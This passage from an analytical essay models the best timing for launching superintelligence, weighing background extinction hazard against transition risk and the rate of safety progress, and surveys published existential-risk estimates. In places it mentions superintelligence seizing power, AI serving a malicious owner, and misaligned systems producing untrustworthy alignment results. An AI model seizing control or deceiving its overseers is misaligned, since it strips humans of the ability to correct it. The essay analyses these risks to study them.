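The same reasoning sets a limit on the wait. After t years the chance of success can't be higher than e^(−λt), even if the launch has become perfectly safe. Launching today gives 1 − r0. A wait therefore can't be worthwhile if it lasts longer than:

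ln[1/(1 − r0)]/λ

With λ at 0.1% a year, this limit is 693 years if r0 is 50%, and about 4,600 years if r0 is 99%. Calculating it requires no assumption about safety progress.

The conclusion depends on the background hazard never falling towards zero. If it halves every century from 0.1% a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of eventual catastrophe without a launch is 13%, and launching today would be better than never launching only if it carried less risk than that. After three centuries the remaining background risk would be about 1.8%, and a launch then would have to carry less risk than that. Someone who favours a permanent ban therefore needs to show that the world can become safe by other means, but not that it is safe now.

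The conclusion also depends on the model giving no value to the years before the launch. With a hazard of 0.01% a year, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 years without superintelligence. Because those years end in extinction, they count for nothing in the model, and a launch today with a 99% probability of killing everyone ranks above never launching. Few people would accept that ranking, and the last part of this derivation avoids it by counting expected years of survival.

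### Actors who fear for their own survival

So far λ has been the hazard for all of humanity. A government may care more about its own survival, or about the survival of its people or ideals. The hazard for these is larger, because a war could destroy one country and leave the rest of the world alive.

Suppose a government believes it has a 2% chance each year of perishing in a war, and that its own superintelligence would end this danger if it worked. With α at 10%, its launch threshold is 17%, while humanity's is 1% if λ is 0.1%. Starting from a 50% risk, the government would launch after 11 years, and humanity's chance of success would be 82% instead of 95%. The government has correctly applied the same rule as everyone else, but to a different hazard.

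Fear of a rival makes the government accept much more risk. If it also sees a 10% chance each year that another country will build superintelligence first and destroy the government's own country, its total hazard is 12% a year and its threshold rises to 55%. It would launch immediately, because the current risk of 50% is below that threshold. The same formula also gives shorter waits when it counts only the lives of existing people, because an individual's yearly chance of dying is higher than humanity's hazard.

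Publishing a new safety technique can therefore backfire. Suppose the transition risk is 30%, and a treaty that takes effect in three years will forbid anyone to launch until that risk has fallen to 1%. The government with the 17% threshold would not launch before the treaty, because the transition risk would still be 22% when it took effect. Humanity would therefore wait about 34 years in all, at a total risk of about 4%. But if somebody publishes a technique that immediately cuts the transition risk to 10%, the government launches the same day, and humanity faces a 10% risk instead of about 4%.

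But this requires special circumstances. Without the coming treaty, the government would have launched after about six years, when the risk fell to 17%, so the technique would have made everyone safer. Keeping safety research secret makes sense only if something is likely to restrain the impatient actor before the risk falls to the level that actor will accept.

### The doubt about a "time of perils"

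In Binder's model, a successful launch ends the danger permanently. This assumption is one version of the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that the present danger is temporary. The hypothesis's name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much the value of reducing extinction risk depends on this hypothesis. In one of his models, humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction per century during the perilous period, and this century's risk can be cut by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, the reduction is worth 16 additional centuries of human life. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the reduction is worth less than half a century. If the period is short but the later risk is 1% per century, it is worth 1.6 centuries. A long and valuable future requires both a short period of danger and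 very low risk after it.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting a large fall in risk are weak, since future technology will be more powerful than the technology that people blame for the present danger. He finds that people who hope humanity will become wiser rarely explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by the enormous factor they need. For example, he estimates that if all countries merged into one, it would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as any single country has now. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but it would do much less against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague, which could presumably reach those planets too.

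The economic argument is better. If richer societies buy more safety, the hazard might rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad objected that an early version of this argument, by Aschenbrenner, made consumption the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry most people come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model meets this objection. In it, better technology directly raises the hazard at any given level of precaution, but the hazard can still fall if policy becomes strict enough. Thorstad's other objection still applies. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country has an incentive to let others pay for it.

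Even if wisdom, wealth or space settlement would end the time of perils, that would not strengthen the case for launching superintelligence. They would lower λ without it, so a world that could become safe this way would have good reason to wait. The case for an early launch depends on superintelligence itself ending the danger. *High risk, low reward* expressly sets that possibility aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in the same paper. Thorstad therefore hasn't refuted this assumption in Binder's model, but the arguments about wisdom, wealth and space settlement don't support it either.

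*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, considers the possibility he left aside. It credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with pointing out that superintelligence is a transition risk, so the danger need not persist. Whether humanity can reach a very low level of risk is what matters, as it was for the crew raising the sail.

The reply suggests that the hazard after success could be low if a benign superintelligence became a singleton, meaning a single power that no rival can challenge, and suppressed the other existential risks. Both sides agree that it would have to suppress nearly all of them permanently. If several countries each had a superintelligence that obeyed it, pandemics might stop being a threat while war remained one. A singleton would protect better against war, but one that served a dictator could itself be an existential catastrophe. The arrangement that could bring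 the lowest hazard after success may therefore carry a higher transition risk.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and presents this as a subjective judgement. I don't have much confidence in the figure, but a chance of that size matters a great deal once the model includes danger after the launch.

### Expected years of survival

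If some residual hazard μ remains after a successful launch, humanity dies out eventually on every path, so the chance of lasting for ever no longer distinguishes between dates. A natural replacement is the expected number of years that humanity survives. At a constant hazard μ this is 1/μ, or 1,000 years if μ is 0.1%. The expected total from launching at date t is:

V(t) = (1 − e^(−λt))/λ + e^(−λt) (1 − r(t))/μ

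The first term counts the years before the launch, and the second counts those after it. To find the threshold, consider what happens if humanity waits one more year. It gains that year. The transition risk falls by αr, which is worth αr/μ further years. But there is a chance λ that a catastrophe strikes during the wait, and this would cost the (1 − r)/μ years that humanity could otherwise expect. Waiting helps if the gains exceed the loss, and multiplying everything by μ gives:

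μ + αr > λ(1 − r)

The launch threshold is therefore:

(λ − μ)/(λ + α)

As μ approaches zero, this threshold becomes Binder's. Without safety progress (α = 0), the threshold becomes 1 − μ/λ, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. A launch with a 99% risk then makes sense only if success would cut the hazard to less than a hundredth of its present level. Bostrom's cut-off for choosing between launching now and never launching has the same form, but uses individual mortality instead of the hazard to humanity.

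The table assumes that λ is 0.1% a year and r0 is 50%. These are again calculations.

| Residual hazard μ | Threshold and wait if α = 10% | Threshold and wait if α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1%, 39 years | 9%, 170 years |
| 0.05% a year | 0.5%, 46 years | 4.5%, 240 years |
| 0.09% a year | 0.1%, 62 years | 0.9%, 401 years |
| 0.1% a year | 0%, never launch | 0%, never launch |

If success only halves the hazard, the threshold also halves, but with fast safety progress the best wait grows by just seven years, because research soon removes the extra risk. If success leaves the hazard unchanged, the threshold is zero and survival gives no reason to launch, however safe the launch becomes. A better quality of life after success might still be a reason. If a year of life after success were worth two years of life before it, μ/2 would replace μ in the numerator, and the threshold would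 be above zero even with μ equal to λ.

Nobody knows μ, so the threshold has to allow for several possibilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that success would leave the hazard at 0.1% a year, and a 10% chance that it would cut it to 0.001%. Because V(t) depends on expected years, we have to average the lifetimes, which are 1,000 and 100,000 years. The average is 10,900 years, the same as a known hazard of about 0.009% would give, and when α is 10% the threshold is 0.9%. Averaging the hazards instead would give about 0.09% and a threshold of only 0.1%, which is too low. The correct threshold supports Cotton-Barratt's side of the dispute, because a modest chance of lasting safety makes it almost as high as if success were certain to end the danger.

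The same arithmetic applies to a world without superintelligence. Suppose that λ, too, has a 90% chance of staying at 0.1% and a 10% chance of being only 0.001%, perhaps because people are better at preventing wars and plagues than they seem. Humanity's expected survival time would then be 10,900 years even if it never launched superintelligence. A successful launch would offer no more than that, so any transition risk would make launching worse than never launching. The case for launching therefore depends on how much superintelligence would raise the chance of lasting safety above humanity's chance of achieving it by other means.

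## The yearly risk of remaining without superintelligence

The background hazard, λ, has a natural part and a human-made part. Scientists can set a firm upper limit on the natural part because humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for about 200,000 years. The human-made part is probably much larger, but threats such as engineered viruses are too new to have a comparable record, so every estimate of it relies on judgement.

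### A ceiling on natural risk

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural part of the risk from how long humanity has survived. This method covers both known and unknown dangers, whereas adding up the risks from a list of natural dangers might omit one that nobody has discovered. Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature had posed a constant yearly hazard λ, the chance of surviving that long would have been e^(−200,000λ). For a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, that chance is about two in a billion, so the true hazard was almost certainly lower.

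Turning this into a ceiling requires an assumption about how lucky humanity might have been. A 10% chance of survival gives λ = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year, and a one-in-a-million chance gives about 1 in 14,000. The 10% is the chance that humanity would have survived 200,000 years under that hazard, not the chance that the hazard is above the ceiling. Starting the record earlier lowers the ceiling, as long as the earlier species faced similar dangers.

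| Start of the record | Years survived | Ceiling, modest confidence (10%) | Ceiling, near certainty (one in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

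One objection is that people can only ask this question if their ancestors survived, however dangerous the world was. If science takes a long time to develop, all scientists will look back on a long history of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with several models. In the simplest, a species has the same chance each year of becoming capable of science. Even if this usually takes far longer than 200,000 years, the ceiling on the yearly risk rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

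The effect is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that reached science would have reached it early. If the hazard were 1 in 1,000 a year and the step to science normally took a million years, a typical species that succeeded would do so in only about 1,000 years. Its scientists would see a short history, unlike the long one we see.

The ceiling fails if science can't arise before some fixed age close to 200,000 years, because every scientist would then see a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. With that much variation between human groups, the timing does not look fixed.

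The fossil record of other species supports the looser upper bounds better than the tightest one. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. That is well below the bound of 1 in 87,000 but above the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000. Humans may be at less risk than a typical mammal because they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, but 1 in 87,000 is the more cautious bound to use, and it allows a risk of about 0.11% per century.

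The method also covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite a warning from Seth Baum that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But these effects would have to be large to matter. For a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk at least fourteenfold, and most of the danger would then be human-made.

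The ceiling also applies only to extinction, not to other existential catastrophes. People 100,000 years ago had no civilisation, so we can infer little from their survival about whether our civilisation could collapse permanently.

### Ord's estimates of human-made risk

The same method barely limits estimates of the extinction risk from nuclear weapons. Humanity has survived 81 years with them, so the 10% ceiling is 2.3/81, or about 2.8% a year. A hazard that high would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century.

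Toby Ord therefore gave his own best guesses in *The Precipice*. The table lists his estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe between 2020 and 2120 from causes other than unaligned AI. Most of these figures are in Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates, and the others are in the essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
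|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology and lasting tyranny | 1 in 50 | 2.00% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
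| Total | | about 9.0% |

Asteroids, at one in a million, are too small to change the total. To convert 9% per century into a yearly hazard, we solve e^(−100λ) = 1 − 0.09:

λ = −ln(0.91)/100 ≈ 0.00094, or about 0.09% a year

Adding the risks assumes that no two of these catastrophes would happen in the same century. If they are independent instead, the total is 8.7%, and λ is still about 0.09%.

This total is close to the 0.1% in the earlier examples, but 96% of it comes from the first three rows, which are dangers that are still hypothetical. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which people already live with, together add only about 0.003% a year.

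New dangers do appear, which is a reason to put a number on unforeseen ones. Ord's 2020 table has no row for "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, but in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the group's fear that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies.

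Ord's figures also depend on his assumption that humanity would take serious steps against these dangers. He thought the total risk, including the risk from AI, would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual. Governments that had agreed on a ban on superintelligence might also cooperate against pandemics, or they might focus on enforcing the ban and neglect everything else.

The estimate of λ also depends on when Ord expected superintelligence. If he thought it would arrive halfway through the century and then remove the other dangers, his 9% would cover only fifty years of exposure, and λ would be about 0.19%. But some of his unforeseen dangers may come from technologies that nobody would invent without superintelligence, and those should not count towards λ.

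### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of nuclear risk usually multiply the chance of a war by the chance that a war would be an existential catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, for example, start from John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 0.03%, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural dangers. Kennedy's estimate is a first-hand judgement, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, because no large nuclear war has ever happened.

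Such assumptions can change the answer a great deal. In Aird's database, a model by David Denkenberger gives a yearly loss of 0.29% of the value of humanity's long-term future from the risk of full-scale nuclear war. Its figure for the damage done by a war comes from a survey sent to 31 researchers, seven of whom replied, including Denkenberger. Anders Sandberg put different inputs into the same model and got 0.051%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century is 0.001% a year. The quantities differ slightly, since a war could damage the future without ending it, but that alone hardly explains an almost 300-fold gap.

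Estimates for engineered pandemics vary even more. James Fodor replied to Ord's 1 in 30 with an estimate of 0.0002% for extinction over the same century, more than 16,000 times lower. He said his figure should not be taken very seriously and was mainly meant to show how far he disagreed. Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the existential risk from biological warfare and terrorism at 0.00019% a year, or about 0.02% per century. Using their estimate instead of Ord's would lower λ from 0.09% to about 0.06%, so most of his λ would remain even after a very large correction to its best-known entry. The rest depends on unforeseen and other human-made dangers, for which there is even less evidence.

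Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If all of them were off by that much in the same direction, λ would be about 0.03% or 0.3%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject and says that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may be appropriate. Fodor's reply suggests that this greater uncertainty is appropriate.

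Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from various causes. Adding the median answers in Aird's database for nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, pandemics and nanotechnology gives about 8.6%, or again roughly 0.1% a year. But 5 of those 8.6 percentage points came from weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has made in the eighteen years since. The two totals are similar because estimates for different risks happen to add up to the same amount. Aird also points out that the estimates are not independent, because many of the people who made them had read one another's work.

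*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) combined public predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus with guesses by Grilo and another researcher. Its estimates for AI were similar to Ord's, but those for synthetic biology were about a third as high.

Ord has since revised his views in *The Precipice Revisited*, though without new numbers. He judges that climate risk has fallen, because emissions are not following the worst projected path and scientists now think extreme warming is less likely. He thinks nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, and he expected arsenals to start growing again. His estimate of nuclear risk in *The Precipice* was low partly because there was no known scientific pathway from a war with the existing arsenals to human extinction, and larger arsenals may weaken that reason.

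These revisions barely affect λ. If Ord tripled his nuclear estimate, his total would rise from 9.0% to 9.2% per century. His view of pandemics matters far more, and the news about pandemics was mixed. Covid exposed weak institutions, and governments spent little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic. But companies produced several vaccines within a year, whereas the previous record was ten years. Ord is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could detect a new virus before anyone knows to look for it.

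### What the forecasting tournament found

The largest organised attempt to forecast these risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events over months or a few years. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts, with rewards for persuasive reasoning. According to the institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

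AI accounted for 3 points of the experts' figure, or half of it, and 0.38 points of the superforecasters'. Taking AI out leaves about 3% and 0.6% over 78 years, or yearly hazards of about 0.04% and 0.008%. These numbers are rough because medians don't subtract exactly. The two groups were furthest apart on engineered pathogens, where the experts' median was 1% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. For nuclear war, the medians were 0.55% and 0.074%.

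Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts on questions whose answers had become known, and found the groups about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI. These results give no strong reason to prefer one group's λ, and accuracy about the next three years may be only weak evidence of accuracy about extinction by 2100.

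The next table shows how these hazards would affect the launch date. It uses the earlier formula with an assumed transition risk of 50% today, so the waits are illustrative.

| Basis for λ | λ per year | Best wait if α = 10% | Best wait if α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers only, at the 1-in-87,000 ceiling | 0.001% | 85 years | 622 years |
| Superforecasters, without AI | 0.008% | 64 years | 414 years |
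| Experts, without AI | 0.04% | 48 years | 256 years |
| Ord, without unaligned AI | 0.09% | 40 years | 180 years |
| Ord, if every estimate is three times too low | 0.3% | 28 years | 77 years |

If safety research moves quickly, even the highest of these hazards allows a wait of almost three decades. The dispute about λ matters much more when progress is slow, because the wait could then be one lifetime or several centuries, depending on λ.

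### Two errors in estimating λ

Including the danger from superintelligence in λ is an easy mistake. Ord's best-known figure, a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, includes a one in ten chance from unaligned AI. Converting the one in six to a yearly hazard gives 0.18%, twice the figure without AI. Using this hazard in the launch model would count the danger from AI twice, as a risk of launching and as a risk of waiting. With slow safety progress (α = 1%), the mistake would shorten the best wait from 180 years to about 119.

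Removing everything to do with AI may remove too much. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never says exactly what his one in ten covers. The risk that a superintelligence seizes power belongs to the transition, but his figure might also include the risks from AI that obeys a malicious owner or makes nuclear deterrence less stable. Systems far short of superintelligence could pose both of these risks, in which case they belong in λ. The chance that somebody breaks a ban and builds superintelligence is a separate quantity, κ, because it depends on how well the ban works.

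The other error is to treat every global catastrophe as existential. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite research suggesting that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, most of them through famine caused by smoke blocking sunlight. Another team expects much less smoke. Even the higher estimate would leave about 3 billion people alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 9% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. That was nine times the chance they gave for extinction.

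In 2003 Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Treating this as an estimate of existential risk implies a λ of about 0.7% a year and, with α at 1%, a best wait of only 19 years. That wait could be much too short, because a civilisation can collapse and be rebuilt.

Counting only extinction, as the tournament's extinction figures do, makes the opposite mistake because it leaves out permanent dictatorships and unrecoverable collapses. Catastrophes may also come in sequence. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. It might also abandon its safety research, or build superintelligence in a hurry under a military government. In that case the war would raise r(t), the transition risk, and an estimate of λ alone would miss the damage.

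### If AI stayed at its present level

A ban signed now would leave existing AI in place. Ord wrote *The Precipice* before chatbots could help anyone plan an experiment, and the tournament ended just before ChatGPT was released, so neither estimate of λ accounts for such systems.

AI could raise λ mainly by helping people make biological weapons. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but Ord argues that the more people are able to cause one, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. Suppose that in any year one capable person in 10 million would try to release a pandemic pathogen, and that 1% of attempts would end in existential catastrophe. With 30,000 capable people, this adds 0.003% a year to λ. With 300,000, it adds 0.03%, a third of Ord's entire λ. The inputs are invented, but they show that it matters a great deal whether AI helps a few experts or many novices.

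The best direct test so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the AI group completed the main set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those that would remain available under a ban today.

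Developers are more worried about people who already have skills and money. In the June 2026 system card for its Mythos 5 model, Anthropic concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. OpenAI restricts access to the model's full hacking abilities.

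Neither document estimates existential risk, nor does the trial. Helping with one stage of making a weapon falls far short of creating a pathogen that kills everyone, and a cyberattack could black out a continent without threatening humanity's survival. Cyberattacks would add more to λ if they interfered with nuclear warning systems or released pathogens from a laboratory. The evidence supports adding something to λ for present-day AI, but doesn't show how much.

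This part of the hazard would keep changing even if AI development stopped. Criminals would keep learning to get around safeguards, and a stolen or openly published model can't be recalled. Biotechnology would keep getting cheaper, so the same advice from the same model would become more dangerous. Defenders would keep learning too, and they could use the same models to find software flaws and design vaccines. Bostrom expects the existential risk of a world without superintelligence to increase as other powerful technologies emerge. If he is right, assuming a constant λ understates the risk of a long wait more than the risk of a short one.

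### The Great Filter and the silence of the sky

Kenzi Amodei's argument from the Great Filter suggests that all these estimates may be too low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and see no civilisation around any of them. If the hard step that explains this is still ahead of us, it probably comes before superintelligence and may be something nobody is preparing for.

*Superintelligence 27* adds a reason to think that the hard step lies ahead. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first. In one, life is so rare that a large region of space produces a single civilisation like ours. In the other, the same region produces a thousand, and nearly all of them soon perish. The second theory puts a thousand times as many people in our position, so under one controversial way of reasoning, we should think it a thousand times more likely than the first. Bostrom leaves this reasoning out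 of his 2026 paper on timing, along with other "arcane" considerations.

Commenters on the guide raised several objections. An AI might destroy the civilisation that built it without leaving the planet, so an empty sky doesn't show that AI is safe. A friendly superintelligence might choose to stay inconspicuous. One commenter thought that the known risks, even combined, are not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the hard step is behind us.

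The numbers support that last objection. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, about 37% of civilisations would survive a thousand years, so there should be plenty to see. For only one in a million to survive that long, the hazard would have to average about 1.4% a year, fifteen times Ord's figure. Someone who believes a filter lies ahead must therefore expect a danger much worse than any on Ord's list, or one that lasts far longer than a thousand years.

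Even then, humanity wouldn't necessarily have reason to hurry. A filter that stopped almost every civilisation must have stopped those that rushed towards superintelligence as well as those that waited. Rushing would help only if very few civilisations had tried it, and our failure to observe other civilisations isn't evidence that few did.

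## The risk of the transition and what waiting does to it

The launch model needs two numbers about superintelligence itself: r0, the transition risk today, and α, the yearly rate at which waiting reduces it. Many people have published figures that look like r0, but most of them are estimates of something else, and nobody has measured α.

### What the published estimates refer to

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists guesses about the danger from AI that range from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The guesses differ partly because people have different disasters in mind. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25%, as MIRI quotes it, is the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not be an existential catastrophe.

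Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question, which was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round, when the mean was 18.3%. The 2023 wording is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe, but the question had no deadline and did not assume that anyone would build superintelligence. A researcher who thought superintelligence would be deadly but impossible to build should therefore have answered close to zero.

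Another 2023 question asked about the outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, and MIRI reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad one. These answers still don't estimate r0, because respondents were presumably judging the risk at the date they expected such AI, after years of further safety work.

The sample is also a problem. Replies came from about 10% of the 19,874 addresses, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. The result can depend heavily on who is asked. When the audience of a public event at Harvard answered a slightly different version of the question before the event, the mean was 50.5%.

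In September 2026 several researchers discussed the risk over a much shorter period. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. A forecast for one decade combines the chance that dangerous AI arrives in that decade with the risk once it arrives. If Hubinger thought the chance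 of arrival was 50%, his figure would imply a risk above 20% once it arrived.

Ord's one in ten also combines several things. It covers a century, includes the chance that nobody builds such an AI in that time, and assumes that humanity takes serious precautions. Forecasting panels add another difficulty, because they often ask about events that are easier to define than an existential catastrophe. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Humanity could survive that, and a permanent dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe, might kill far fewer people. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has a forecast closer to the danger of dictatorship, in which experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of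 the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. But such a change would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever reverse it.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to estimating r0, because their claim concerns superintelligence built with present methods. They argue that the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. Engineers also train neural networks rather than design them part by part, so they can't inspect a system's plans. If this is right, r0 is close to 100%. The risk might still be much lower after fifty years of work on different methods.

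| Source of the estimate | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, 2020 to 2120, with serious precautions |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | median 10%, mean 18.3% | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, at any date |
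| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | Extinction caused by AI within a decade |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | near certainty | Extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

### From a forecast to the risk today

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability F that superintelligence will cause an existential catastrophe this century. Let p be the chance that it arrives this century, and T the number of years until it does. Ignoring the small chance of an earlier catastrophe from another cause, F is p times the transition risk at that date, or p r0 e^(−αT). The risk today is therefore:

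r0 = (F/p) e^(αT)

The table shows the r0 implied by a forecast of 10% if superintelligence is certain to arrive. If the chance that it arrives is only 50%, every figure doubles.

| Years until launch | r0 if α = 1% | r0 if α = 5% | r0 if α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| 20 | 12% | 27% | 74% |
| 40 | 15% | 74% | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because even a 100% risk of catastrophe today would fall to 1.8% after forty years at that rate. A forecaster who expects a 10% risk after forty years must believe that progress will be slower.

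Using the forecast as r0 is a mistake, because it counts the expected safety work twice. Suppose the launch is twenty years away, α is 5% and λ is 0.1%. A forecast of 10% then means that r0 is 27%, and the best wait is 53 years. Putting 10% into the launch formula would give 33 years, which is too short by the twenty years of research already included in the forecast.

### Why the rate matters more than the starting risk

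By the earlier rule, waiting helps when α is greater than λ(1 − r0)/r0. With λ at 0.1%, a person who puts r0 at 10% should wait if α is above 0.9% a year, and a person who puts it at 50% should wait if α is above 0.1%. So most of the higher estimates of r0 support some delay, as long as research makes at least modest progress.

How much waiting reduces the risk depends mainly on α. If α is 10%, launching at the best date has a 97% chance of success when the initial risk is 10%, and a 95% chance when it is 50%. If α is 1%, the chances are 90% and 77%, so waiting achieves almost nothing when the initial risk is 10%.

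α still matters even if doom is nearly certain. If the risk starts at 99%, an α of 1% would nearly double the chance of success in one year, from 1% to about 2%. But if present methods can't work at all, research on them may leave the risk at 99% for decades, until somebody finds a different one. People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about r0 could therefore disagree about what the next ten years of waiting would achieve.

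### What could reduce the risk

Alignment research might speed up or slow down over time. More people may join the field, and their experiments should become more relevant as the systems they study become more like the first superintelligence. But researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. If these effects cancelled out, the risk might fall by a steady one percentage point a year, as in the earlier example. That would require α to rise from 2% a year when the risk is 50% to about 10% when it is 10%, and to 50% or more when it is 2%.

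AI systems could do some of this research. A thousand copies of a capable system might try more ideas in a month than human researchers could in years. They could also speed up work on making AI more powerful, so α would rise only if developers assigned enough of them to safety. People would also have to check the results, and they would have good reason to distrust an alignment proof from a system that might be misaligned.

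Better tests reduce the risk in a different way, because they can stop people from launching an unsafe system even though they don't make the system itself safe. Their value depends on institutions. If a company must launch by a certain date or lose its funding, a failed test won't change what it does. The same test could reduce the risk if a regulator had the power to stop the launch, even without any new discovery about alignment.

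Yudkowsky and Soares hope for genetically enhanced researchers, but that would take much longer. Such people might help more with alignment than with building AI, because developers can build AI by trial and error but may get only one attempt at aligning the first superintelligence. But they would also speed up AI in general, and they might have aims that others don't share.

Suppose that r0 is 50%, and that α stays at 1% for the 25 years it takes to raise and educate these researchers, then rises to 10%. With a high background hazard of 1% a year, the year-by-year rule favours launching at once, which gives a 50% chance of success. Waiting about 40 years would raise the chance to 61%. Waiting makes sense only if people can foresee the rise in α, because the first 25 years alone aren't worth the wait.

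### What could raise the risk during a wait

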